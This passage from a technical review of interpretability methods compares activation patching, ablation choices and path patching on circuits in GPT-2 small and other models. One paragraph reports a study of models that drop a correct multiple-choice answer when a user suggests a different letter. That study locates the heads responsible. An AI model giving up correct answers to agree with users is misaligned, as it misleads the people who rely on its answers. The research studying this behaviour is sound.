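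They scored the results against 13 heads from the main classes in Wang and colleagues' circuit. When they measured logit difference, the swap detected seven and noise detected eight. When they measured the probability of the right name, each detected six, but not the same six. Neither method flagged many heads that Wang and colleagues had left out, but treating undetected heads as irrelevant would have ruled out roughly half of the 13 with either replacement.

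Noise also gave the effect of head 0.10 the wrong sign. Restoring the head's clean output in the noised run made the prediction worse, so the head looked harmful. Wang and colleagues had evidence that this first-layer head helps by attending from the second "John" to the first and signalling the repetition. Under noise, that attention pattern largely disappeared. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the head's normal behaviour because the head reads the noised embedding directly. The swap never produced this error. If noise can give an effect the wrong sign, it can presumably also bring an effect close to zero, and the head would then be left off the list.

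Noise also disrupted attention in the late layers. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the answer into the prediction give "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. The swap kept this pattern with the names' roles exchanged, whereas noise left attention split between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. When Zhang and Nanda restored the values of the heads that steer this attention, they recovered the whole logit difference after the swap (1.04 on the normalised scale) but only 0.49 of it after noise. A researcher who used noise would have credited those heads with about half of the logit difference.

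When the metric is probability, the swap can hide heads that work against the right answer. It lowers the probability of "Mary" from 0.48 to 0.03, so no patch can lower it by more than another 0.03. Head 11.10, one such head, scored −0.022, which did not reach the detection cut-off of −0.027. Noise lowered the probability only to 0.13, which left enough range to detect the head. Logit difference has no such floor, and it detected the head under both replacements.

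The choice of token affected the results more than the choice of method. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", both noise and the swap missed heads 9.6 and 10.0 under every metric. When they changed the first two names instead, five of the six combinations of method and metric detected all three main copying heads, but none detected the heads that steer them.

### The greater-than task

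Zhang and Nanda also compared the two methods on Hanna and colleagues' war-and-years sentences. These combine 120 nouns that can have a duration, centuries from 11 to 17, and start years from 02 to 98, so that every prompt has at least one valid and one invalid ending. Over 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave valid endings 81.7 percentage points more probability than invalid ones.

Hanna and colleagues' counterfactual sets the last two digits of the start year to 01, which removes the true year and also supplies a false one. When they fed 01 to the circuit and the true year to the rest of the model, the score fell to −36.6 points, meaning that the model now preferred wrong endings. GPT-2 favours endings within 15 or 20 years of the start, so with 01 as the start it favours the first decades of the century, which are too early for most prompts. There would be no particular reason to expect this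 preference if the patch had only removed the year. Li and Janson call this effect spoofing, and the counterfactual produces it on purpose, so the size of a head's effect doesn't measure how much information the patch removed.

Zhang and Nanda averaged over 300 such prompts. These are the heads whose clean output helped when restored:

| Measure | After the swap to 01 | After noise |
|---|---|---|
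| Logit difference | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4 | 0.9, 7.10, 8.10, 9.1, 10.4 |
| Probability of valid years | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 5.5, 6.1, 6.9, 7.10, 7.11, 8.8, 9.1 |
| KL divergence | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 5.5, 6.1, 6.9, 7.10, 7.11, 8.8, 9.1 |

They describe the two sets as mostly disjoint and the noise results as inconsistent with the earlier circuit. That is fair for logit difference. Noise also flagged heads 6.1, 8.6 and 9.5 as harmful, so the methods had only three of the ten detected heads in common.

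Noise does better in the other two rows. The seven heads in Hanna and colleagues' main circuit are 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1. Under probability or KL divergence, noise detected five of them, including 5.5 and 8.8, which the swap missed under every measure. The swap found 8.11, which noise missed under every measure, and both missed 5.1. Excluding heads based on either list alone would therefore have lost part of the circuit. However, the circuit is not a neutral standard for this comparison, because Hanna and colleagues used the 01 swap to find it.

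On a third task, completing Python documentation in a four-layer model, the lists of heads again changed with the method, but heads 3.0 and 3.6 appeared in all of them. Strong heads tend to be listed whichever replacement is used. Those that appear in only some lists are near the cut-off, and a researcher has to decide whether to exclude them.

### The constant that does the least harm

Li and Janson quantified the disagreement by measuring the loss on the indirect object task under six replacements for each attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 small. Their matched counterfactual replaced the names in each prompt with random distinct ones. The second column below gives each method's rank correlation with the matched counterfactual, which is 1 when both methods put the components in the same order. The third column gives, for the median component, the loss under optimal ablation divided by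 the loss under that row's method.

| Replacement | Rank correlation | Optimal loss as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Random other prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over task prompts | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Matched counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

Zero, the means, the random prompt and the optimal constant all replace the component's output with a value that doesn't depend on x. Li and Janson call this total ablation, because the component can no longer pass on anything about the input. They prove that the optimal constant never does worse than any other total ablation. A replacement drawn at random, without regard to x, does as well on average as the average of the constants it might draw, and that average can't be better than the result of the best constant.

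Since all these methods delete the same information, any loss above the optimal one must come from spoofing. For the median component, spoofing accounts for about 89% of the loss under zero ablation and two-thirds of the loss under mean ablation. Ranking heads by zero ablation therefore mostly measures how much inserting a zero disrupts the model.

This matters less for ruling heads out, because replacing a head's output with the optimal constant can't change the predictions more than zeroing it does. If zeroing a head barely changes the predictions, the model doesn't need that head's output to vary across these prompts, at least while the other heads are there to compensate. A large loss under zero ablation doesn't settle whether the model needs that variation. Crude ablations therefore tend to keep too many heads, provided that the loss measures distance from the normal output, so that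 helpful and harmful effects can't cancel.

The proof doesn't cover matched counterfactuals. They are partial ablations, because x′ depends on x and may contain some of the information the patch was meant to remove. Li and Janson still consider matched counterfactuals the best of the earlier measures of deletion when a good pair exists. They take the correlation of 0.907 as support for their own method.

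Optimal ablation brings back the problem that Wang and colleagues avoided. If a* is optimized only on the task's own sentences, it can include any useful information those sentences share. For example, if a head always signals a repeated name, a constant containing that signal could replace the head's output with almost no loss. A small optimal loss therefore rules the head out as a source of information that varies within the dataset, but doesn't test its constant contribution.

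### Does the choice still matter in newer work?

In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) studied a transformer for symbolic regression, which reads numerical data and writes a formula that fits it. For each operator, they searched for the smallest set of heads and MLP blocks that kept the model writing that operator when all other components were replaced. When they used averages over 1,000 training equations as the replacements, the circuits for addition and multiplication contained no components.

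Those operators are so common in the training data that the model still produces them when its encoder components are patched. The search could then discard every component without reducing performance, which, taken literally, rules out the whole encoder.

For these two operators, van Breda and Acar switched to activations from equations in which another operator replaces the target. With every component patched this way, the model ranked addition first in 16% of cases instead of 93%, but still ranked it in the top three in 99%. For sine, by contrast, averages worked better. They removed it from the top three completely, while activations from other operators left it there in 24% of cases and activations from cosine alone left it there in 70%. Van Breda and Acar recommend averages where they work, because the resulting circuits were smaller and passed their tests more often. Their practice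 of patching every component first is even more useful, because if the behaviour survives, the same replacement can't be used to rule out any component.

A circuit can also pass under one replacement and fail under another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits in which every excluded connection carries its activation from the counterfactual prompt. When averages replaced those activations, the circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B. The two circuits that failed depended on the excluded connections to supply what both prompts share.

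Results vary less between ablation methods on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads by the effect of ablating each one alone and checks how well the ranking identifies backup heads, which take over when others fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, zero ablation scored 0.603, resampling 0.691 and mean ablation 0.753.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested whether the damage from an ablation depends on what the component computes. MambaVision is an image classifier that mixes attention with another kind of layer. Mean-ablating one of its blocks adds a vector to the residual stream, equal to the block's mean output minus its actual output. As a control, they shuffled this vector's entries and added the result at the same place. Shuffling preserves the vector's size but removes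 its alignment with what the block computed.

On 50,000 images, mean ablation of one block in the smallest model lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The shuffled vector lowered it by almost the same amount, with a mean difference between −0.044 and +0.016 points. Most of the loss reflected how sensitive the network is at that point. In DeiT-Small, a classifier that uses only attention, real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their controls, so the test can detect content when a block contains it.

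The result needs careful interpretation because ablating blocks in MambaVision does little damage, and the share of that damage due to content was about as large as in the attention-only model Swin-T. The control can also be harsher than the ablation. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled vector caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. These results are also for whole blocks rather than single heads. Still, if some parts of a network are sensitive to any perturbation, heads there will score high whatever information they carry. With a relative cut-off such as two standard deviations, those high scores could also raise the threshold for every other head.

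Resampling uses only real activations, yet it did significantly more damage than the mean in seven of the 12 blocks and significantly less in none. Kousar and Zia attribute this to the size of the change. The squared distance between two independent draws is on average twice the squared distance from one draw to the mean, so resampling moves the activation about √2 times as far.

Changing the replacement can cast doubt on a finding without settling whether it is true. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted separate circuits for copying rare and common tokens in five Pythia models, then tested whether connections found for only one frequency range helped most on that range. Under resampling they did, by a small but significant 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points of accuracy. The advantage was at most 1.2 points under zero ablation and not significant under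 mean ablation, so Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to resampling. That conclusion seems premature. Zero ablation left the larger models near chance, so there was little to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in the three largest models was bigger than under resampling, at roughly 5 to 7 points, but too variable to be significant.

Other studies found that the choice of replacement made little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) knocked out the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for school maths problems, and performance fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples to add one to every sum. Using zeros, averages or prompt-specific replacements in the responsible heads returned it to ordinary addition every time.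 *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used zero ablation on five models and six tasks and reached the same conclusions with averages.

All three studies tested groups of components that the researchers had already identified as important, where agreement is easiest to get. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) comes closer to the question of exclusion. It compares four kinds of counterfactual in ESM-3, a protein model, and concludes that the choice affects the size of the circuit more than the mechanism it reveals. A circuit's size is the number of components left in, so the choice of counterfactual did change which components were excluded.

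### What ablations offer that matched pairs do not

Ablation with zeros, averages or optimised constants works on any set of prompts, without hand-built pairs or aligned tokens. Li and Janson point out that matched pairs require someone to decide, for each new task, what counts as a neutral version of the prompt. This is manageable for names and years, but a broad behaviour, such as writing in a consistent style, may have no single word to swap.

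Ablations that don't use matched prompts can also expose information that a matched pair holds constant. For instance, if a head makes names more likely by the same amount on every prompt, zeroing the head removes that effect. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation to remove heads completely, partly because mean ablation hardly distinguished between groups of heads in a pilot. The paper therefore takes a large effect only as evidence that the model is sensitive to losing the heads completely, not as an estimate of what they normally contribute.

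Suppose a head shows no effect under a matched pair but a large effect under zero ablation. Either the head supplies a feature that both prompts share, or setting its output to zero caused the damage. Replacing the output with an average over prompts that lack the suspected feature can help to tell these apart. The ABC sentences, for example, lack the repeated name. If the damage persists, the head probably supplies the feature. If it disappears, the zero is the more likely cause.

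## Restricting a patch to one path through the model

When researchers replace a head's output, every later part of the model receives the replacement. The head's direct effect is the part of the change that reaches the logits through the residual stream without passing through another head. The indirect effect is the rest, which reaches the logits by changing where later heads attend or what they write. Activation patching measures the two together. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 2 directly but lowers it by 1.9 through a later head. Patching the whole head then shows an effect of 0.1, and a researcher may rule out the head even though both effects are substantial.

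A head's direct effect can be estimated without patching. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* explains that the final rescaling step (layer norm) is nearly linear and the matrix multiplication after it is exactly linear, so the logits split into one contribution per component. Multiplying a head's output by the matrix's columns for "Mary" and "John" gives its direct contribution to the logit difference. This figure includes the head's constant part, which a matched pair would cancel. It excludes the head's influence on other heads, which path patching can measure.

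### One sender and its receivers

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in their 2022 study of the indirect object task. The researcher picks one head as the sender and one or more receivers. A receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the residual stream after the last layer.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and store the sender's output.
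3. Run it on the clean prompt again with the sender's counterfactual output in place. Freeze every other head by overwriting its output with the one stored in step 1, but let the MLP layers and layer norms recompute. Record the value each receiver would take in this run.
4. Run it on the clean prompt once more, leaving the sender alone. Insert the recorded values at the receivers, let everything after them recompute, and compare the logit difference with that of step 1.

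Step 3 isolates the path by freezing the outputs of the other heads, so the sender's change can't reach the receiver through a third head, as it otherwise might.

If the sender is head 8.6 and the receiver is the query of head 9.9 at the final "to", then in step 4 head 9.9 has an altered query but clean keys and values, so it may attend to a different name and write a different vector. Heads in layers 10 and 11 then respond to that vector as they normally would. The patch therefore restricts the path only up to the receiver, and the measured effect includes every route from there to the output. If the receiver is instead the final residual stream, no later head can respond, so the patch measures the sender's direct effect.

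A head's "direct" effect here includes paths through MLP layers, because Wang and colleagues recompute those layers. On this task, knocking out any single MLP layer after the first does little, but knocking out all of them except the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1, so the wrong name gets a higher logit than the correct one. Some of a head's direct effect may therefore depend on what the MLPs do with its output. Freezing the MLPs as well would define direct effects more narrowly, and some heads could then look less important.

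### Giving every path its own input

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method in 2023 from one sender and its receivers to any set of paths between input and output. Their running example is a network of two layers, f0 and f1, each of which adds its output to its input as a transformer layer does:

A(x) = f0(x) + x

G(x) = f1(A(x)) + A(x)

The value A is used twice, once by f1 and once in the final sum, and each use of A involves x twice. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues copy every shared part of the computation until each path starts from its own copy of the input:

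G_T(x0, x1, x2, x3) = f1( f0(x3) + x2 ) + f0(x1) + x0

The input x0 goes straight to the output, x1 passes through f0 only, x2 through f1 only, and x3 through f0 and then f1. When all four are equal, the network computes what it did before. To test the claim that f1 does not use what f0 writes, a researcher sets x3 to the counterfactual input and leaves the other three clean. If the claim is right, the output stays the same.

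With some invented functions, f0(x) = 2x and f1(a) = −a/2, a clean input of 2 and a counterfactual input of 4 give:

| Copies set to the counterfactual | Path tested | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 3 | 0 |
| x1 | f0 to output | 7 | +4 |
| x3 | f0 to f1 to output | 1 | −2 |
| x1 and x3 | everything through f0 | 5 | +2 |

The last row is ordinary activation patching of f0, and its effect is smaller than the direct effect alone. If f1 returned −a instead of −a/2, the two paths would contribute +4 and −4, and patching f0 as a whole would not change the output. The separate effects add up to the total effect here because the output is a sum. In a deeper network, they may not, because later layers process both changes together.

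A hypothesis in this framework is a list of paths that matter. The researcher feeds the counterfactual input to every other path and measures how much the output changes. The result is a version of what Pearl called a path-specific effect, with a deterministic network in place of a probabilistic model.

All the excluded paths receive the same counterfactual prompt. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues justify this with an example in which three components compute the same function and a fourth averages their outputs. If the three components receive the same counterfactual, the average is a value the model could produce on its own, but if they receive different ones, the average may never occur in normal use, and later layers may process it abnormally.

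Paths can also cancel when they share a counterfactual. Suppose that on some dataset f0 erases what is in the stream, so that f0(x) is about −x. The path through f0 and the path around it each have a large effect when tested alone, but together they contribute almost nothing. A researcher can then exclude both paths together but neither one alone. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues accept this because their claims cover only the dataset tested, though the cancellation may fail on other inputs.

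The set of paths depends on how finely the researcher divides the computation. In GPT-2 small, the researcher can treat an attention layer as one node or as 12 heads, and can split each head again by token position. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. At each layer, a path can go through one of the 12 heads or skip them, then go through the MLP or skip it. That gives 26 options per layer and about 10^17 paths over 12 layers, before splitting by position. This is too many to test one at a time, so the order of the search matters.

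### Tracing the indirect object circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards, using the ABC sentences described earlier as counterfactuals. They first measured every head's direct effect on the logits at the final "to". Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 increased it. Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had large effects.

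To check that the first three heads copy names, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer. They multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended only to that name, and converted the result into logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for each of the three, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

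Next they looked for heads that influence the three copying heads. A head can do this through their values, keys or queries. They set aside the values because the copying heads seemed simply to copy the names they attend to, and the keys because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its key probably holds little information about the task. These are reasonable arguments rather than measurements, so the search would have missed any head that acts only through values or keys.

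Four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) had a clear effect through the queries. Patching all four on this path made the copying heads attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". So these four heads normally steer the copying heads' attention away from the repeated name.

None of the four heads stood out in the first sweep, so a researcher who measured only direct effects would have ruled them out. But the circuit hardly works without them. Ablating all four reduces its logit difference from about 3.10 to 0.24. Head 8.6 contributes little to the logits directly on these prompts, but it would be wrong to shorten this to "8.6 does not contribute".

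The remaining steps repeat the procedure with the newly found heads as receivers:

| Receiver | Position of the sender's output | Heads with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final residual stream | "to" | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 raise the right answer; 10.7, 11.10 lower it |
| Queries of 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 raise it |
| Values of 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | second "John" | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 raise it |
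| Keys of 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | second "John" | 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 raise it; 0.1, 3.0 lower it |
| Keys of the induction heads | the word after the first "John" | 2.2, 4.11 raise it |

The induction heads in the last row, such as 5.5 and 6.9, look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. They can do this only if another head has already recorded, at that following token's position, which token came before it. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 provide this information.

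Heads 0.1 and 3.0 each help the right answer through the values of the four steering heads and hurt it through those heads' keys. Patching either head as a whole combines the two effects, so the result could be small even if both effects were large. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 were not among the heads found through the values, which Wang and colleagues judged the most important input. They entered the circuit only because of a separate sweep through the keys.

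A failed test also rules out a head only as a sender on the tested path, not as a member of the circuit. Wang and colleagues found no significant effect through the queries of the steering heads, or through the queries of the induction heads at the second "John", but several of the heads that failed these tests act through other inputs.

A backward search can also miss heads after an early mistake, because it tests heads only as senders to receivers already found. If a researcher wrongly drops head 8.6 at the second step, any head that works only through 8.6 won't be properly tested. The five sweeps in the table account for 18 of the circuit's 26 heads. The other eight are backup heads, which Wang and colleagues found by repeating the first sweep after knocking out the three copying heads.

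### How much a path result proves

Freezing can also test a suspected route. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied models that give up a correct multiple-choice answer when the user adds a remark such as "I think the answer is B". In Google's Gemma-2-2b, they identified "reader" heads, which attend mostly to the suggested letter, and later "writer" heads, which attend mostly elsewhere but strongly affect the answer. They then patched three readers with their outputs from the prompt without the remark, which restored the correct answer in 17 of 76 cases. When they also froze three writers at their values from the prompt with the remark, the same patch restored the correct answer in only one case.

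Gupta and colleagues also patched three random heads from the same layers. This restored 10 answers, but only three with the writers frozen. The writers evidently pass on changes from other heads too, so the route through them isn't specific to the readers. Freezing the writers removed 16 of the 17 answers restored by patching the readers, and seven of the 10 restored by patching the random heads. With one random set and counts this low, it is hard to tell whether those losses differ.

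The same numbers are better evidence for ruling out other routes than for establishing the route through the writers. With the writers frozen, the three readers could still affect the answer directly or through any other head, but they did so in only 1 of 76 cases. On this test, the readers therefore have almost no influence outside the writers, whatever else the writers transmit.

The sign of a direct effect can also be hard to interpret. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies path patching to a small transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in colliders. Over 2,000 jets, head 0.1 had a direct effect of +4.25, while head 0.2 and three heads in the next layer had effects between −1.13 and −2.95. The paper argues that the clean activations of these four heads make sense only alongside the signal from 0.1, so inserting one of them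 alone into a corrupted run creates an inconsistency. Wang and colleagues concluded that heads 10.7 and 11.10 work against the right answer, but the paper doesn't draw that conclusion about these four.

This is plausible for the three heads in the second layer. It is less plausible for head 0.2, which is in the same layer as 0.1 and so never receives its output. A negative direct effect may mean that a head suppresses the answer or that the patch created a combination the model cannot use. Patching in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, would help distinguish these explanations.

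### Pruning heads before patching

Path patching takes many more runs than patching whole heads. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head. Each later head has three inputs, and all 144 heads can also act directly on the logits, which makes 28,656 combinations of sender and receiver. All combinations can share the two initial runs, but each needs two more, or about 57,000 runs for a single pair of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 prompt pairs. Searching backwards from the logits avoids most of the combinations, but larger models still have more heads to test.

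One response is to estimate the effects from gradients, though this can miss components, as described earlier. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses such estimates for the connections between components.

Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, keep the exact patching but give it fewer heads to test. Their starting point is an automated version of the 2022 search. It begins with the logits as the receiver, selects heads whose effects stand out from the rest by a set number of standard deviations, makes those heads the next receivers and continues until it finds no more. Their accelerated version first discards heads with a pruning algorithm:

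1. Score every head by the size of its weights and its activations on clean prompts, and keep the high scorers.
2. Score every head again, using the difference between its activations on clean and counterfactual prompts.
3. Merge the two sets of survivors.
4. Run path patching on the merged set only.

The second score alone would discard some heads a circuit needs. A head that always attends to the previous token has almost the same attention pattern on both prompts, so it tends to score low, even if the task depends on it. The first score can identify such heads, but it misses many that become active only on particular inputs. Both scores measure how large something is, not whether the output depends on it.

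The savings are large. Across four models and five tasks, pruning removed between 56% and 74% of the heads, and the whole procedure needed 2.45 to 14.87 times less computation than standard path patching. The circuits overlap with the standard ones to very different degrees:

| Model and task | Heads, standard | Heads, accelerated | Heads in both | Performance, standard | Performance, accelerated |
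|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 21 | 19 | 18 | 97% | 82% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 8 | 18 | 7 | 80% | 77% |
| GPT-2 large, indirect object | 193 | 92 | 92 | 93% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | 62 | 36 | 35 | 76% | 76% |

Performance here is the share of the model's logit difference that remains when every head outside the circuit takes its activation from the counterfactual prompt. The accelerated version recovered about 64% of the heads that the full search kept in the standard circuit, on average across all 20 combinations of model and task.

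Some of those exclusions were probably right. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the accelerated circuit performs as well with 36 heads as the standard one does with 62, so the full search had kept heads the circuit didn't need. In GPT-2 large, the accelerated circuit has 101 fewer heads than the standard one and performs a quarter worse, so at least some of the missing heads mattered in combination.

The standard circuits are not a reliable benchmark either. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the automated search returned between 13 and 115 heads, depending on its two cut-offs. Andersen and colleagues also compared it with a manual search on five tasks in that model. The automated search found 59 of the 67 heads in the manual circuits, but it also included 33 others.

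Pruning, however, excludes heads without a causal test. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, it removed two of the 21 heads in the standard circuit, and 18 of the remaining 19 reached the final circuit. Andersen and colleagues acknowledge that no later step can recover a pruned head. If a study uses the accelerated version, a missing head may have had a small effect on every path tested, or it may never have been tested. Readers can tell which is true if the study reports the pruned heads, and patching a random sample of those heads would show how many mattered.

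### Following one complete path

The 2022 algorithm fixes the route from sender to receiver, but not the route from the receiver to the output. When Wang and colleagues patched the path from head 5.5 to the values of head 8.6, the change in 8.6 could reach the logits through any later head. The score therefore measures the combined effect of all routes that contain this connection.

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, measure one complete route from the input embeddings to the logits. For a path through components a, b and c, they compute how much each one's output changes when only the previous one's change reaches it:

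Δa = a(x′) − a(x)

Δb = b(s_b + Δa) − b(s_b)

Δc = c(s_c + Δb) − c(s_c)

Here s_b and s_c are the inputs that b and c normally receive on the clean prompt. Adding Δc to the final residual stream and converting the result to logits gives the effect of this path alone. In the notation of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, this test makes only one copy of the input counterfactual. Each test takes little compute because it reruns only the components on the path. A variant removes the path's contribution instead of replacing it with a counterfactual one.

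There are too many paths to test them all, so the search builds them backwards from the logits, one component at a time, and extends a partial path only if its score reaches a threshold. This assumes that an extension never contributes more than the partial path does, which can be false. If two earlier heads push a component in opposite directions by the same amount, the component hardly changes. The search then stops there and tests neither head on that route, although each would have a large effect alone.

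With a threshold of 0.0001, the method recovered 97.5% of the components in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6% of the connections between them, so a path-level search can find nearly all the same heads and still link them differently. The component figure has two caveats. Brunello and colleagues excluded heads that lower the right answer's score from their detailed comparison and kept only paths that raise it, so the search would have left out 10.7 and 11.10 by design. Lowering the threshold also adds components outside the known circuit, which makes it easier to include the known ones.

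Removing paths and replacing them with counterfactual ones led to somewhat different sets of components. Each set lacked at least one head or other component of the reference circuit, but together they contained the whole circuit.

On the MIB benchmark, the counterfactual variant was among the best methods for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Its circuits had a distance of 0.02 from the full model's behaviour, where 0 is perfect and random selection scores 0.75. On a Qwen2.5 model the distance was 0.57, not far below the 0.72 of random selection, while the best method reached 0.01. Brunello and colleagues suspect that the search found too few connections in the deeper model. A lower threshold would find more, but the computation required grows exponentially as the threshold falls. A head's absence from the Qwen2.5 circuit is therefore only weak evidence that the head plays no part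 in the task, since the search may have stopped before reaching the paths that run through it.

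## Using several counterfactuals to find what a head carries

Path patching can locate the components that use a head's output, but it doesn't show what information the output holds. To find out, researchers repeat the patching on the same clean prompts with several sets of counterfactuals, each changing a different property. Suppose patching a head has an effect when the counterfactuals change a name but none when they change only the name's position. Either result alone would show only whether the head matters for that pair of clean and counterfactual prompts. Together, they suggest that the head carries the name and not its position.

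In the toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", head 0.0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". If the counterfactual replaces both words, noising the head shows that the completion depends on it, but doesn't show which word the head depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest two more datasets, one that replaces only "Nobel" and one that replaces only "Peace". Noising the head should break the completion with the first dataset but not with the second, because the head copies "Nobel" whatever word follows.

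### Name changes in the indirect object sentence

Heimersheim and Nanda also list ways to change the names in "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the answer is "Mary". We can predict which heads should drop out in each case from the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. In that circuit, previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11), duplicate-token heads (0.1 and 3.0) and induction heads (5.5 and 6.9) locate the first occurrence of the repeated name. The steering heads, which Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads, then turn attention away from that name, and the copying heads output the other one.

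The last column of this table is a prediction from that account, not a measurement.

| Counterfactual names | What changes | What stays fixed | Heads that should drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Alice … John | the answer | the repeated name, both positions | all except the copying heads |
| Alice and Mary … Alice | the repeated name | the answer, both positions | duplicate-token, induction and copying heads |
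| Alice and Bob … Alice | both names | both positions, the repetition | duplicate-token and induction heads |
| Mary and John … Mary | which name is in which position | both positions, the repetition | duplicate-token and induction heads |
| John and Mary … Mary | which name repeats, and so the answer and its position | the first two names, the repetition | previous-token heads |
| John and Mary … Alice | whether a name repeats | the first two names | previous-token heads |
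| Alice and Mary … John | the first name, and whether a name repeats | the other two names | heads that track only grammar |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | all names, and whether one repeats | the sentence frame | heads that track only grammar |

Two counterfactuals that remove the same repetition can give different patching results. Heimersheim and Nanda list "John and Mary … Alice" and "Alice and Mary … John" together, and both remove the repeated name. But in the first, the previous-token heads act before the changed name appears, so patching them at that earlier position must have exactly zero effect, whereas in the second, the first name is different, so patching the same heads can have an effect.

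Descriptions of a counterfactual can also be ambiguous. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "Mary and John … Mary" as changing the positions of the names without changing which one is the subject and which the indirect object. The same description could equally fit "Mary and John … John", where the answer is still "Mary" but now comes first. In their example, the answer changes but its position doesn't. Papers that print the counterfactual sentence avoid this ambiguity.

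The choice of names also affects what the score measures. *MIB* points out that replacing a name with a random one in the counterfactual changes the task from producing the right name to choosing it over a random name.

The heads Zhang and Nanda detected depended on which names they changed. They missed most of the copying heads when they changed the second "John", and missed the steering heads when they changed the first two names. They suggest that changing the second "John" traces the answer's value or position, while changing the first two names shows where the model processes their values. They probably missed the steering heads partly because they used denoising, since restoring a steering head can't direct attention to "Mary" if that name is no longer in the sentence. They recommend trying several tokens when a task allows it.

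### Separating the repeated name from its position

In 2022, Wang and colleagues moved the repeated name without changing it to find out what the steering heads carry. None of the name changes in the table does this. The steering heads could carry a signal that makes the copying heads avoid the word "John", or one that makes them avoid the place where "John" first appeared. Both signals have the same result on the original prompts.

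Wang and colleagues started from the task's usual sentences, such as the one in which John gives Mary a drink, and used three changes:

- They replaced both names with random ones in the same positions, which keeps the position information but makes the name information irrelevant.
- They swapped the first two names, so that "John" still repeats but first appears in the other position.
- They replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which reverses both the name and the position.

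By combining these changes, they made a dataset for every combination of two positions and three kinds of name information, including the original. They then patched the outputs of all four steering heads at once, let the rest of the model recompute, and measured the logit difference between the original right and wrong names.

| Repeated name in the patched activations | Original position | Other position |
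|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the name's position while keeping the name itself lowers the logit difference by 4.54, enough to make the model prefer the wrong name. Using an unrelated name in the same position lowers it by 1.10. A researcher who only replaced names would have measured this smaller effect, spread over four heads, and might have ruled some of them out.

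The two kinds of information nearly add up. Wang and colleagues approximate the table with

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · S_pos + 0.99 · S_tok

where S_pos is 1 for the original position and −1 for the other. S_tok is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. All six measured values are higher than this formula predicts, by 0.28 on average. Adding that constant would reduce the average error to about 0.10. It may reflect a preference for the right name that doesn't depend on the steering heads.

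To find out what kind of position information the steering heads carry, Wang and colleagues also patched them from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. The heads therefore don't depend on the name's absolute position in the text, and Wang and colleagues expect that they mostly carry the distance between occurrences.

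The steering heads attend mainly to the second "John", where they can read the name directly, but the position of the first "John" has to come from other heads. Wang and colleagues suspected that the duplicate-token and induction heads supply it, so they patched those heads in the same way. Activations from sentences with altered positions produced at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the steering heads, while activations from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position produced less than 8%.

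This is good evidence that these heads supply the position, and it rules them out as an important source of the name, though a little less firmly than the percentages suggest. If the 8% refers to the drop of 4.54, the effect could be as large as 0.36, about a third of what the steering heads themselves lose when the name changes. The heads were also patched as a group, so an individual head could differ from the rest. Wang and colleagues didn't check the weights to see whether the duplicate-token heads copy position information, and they listed this as a missing validation.

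### Three corruptions of a Python docstring

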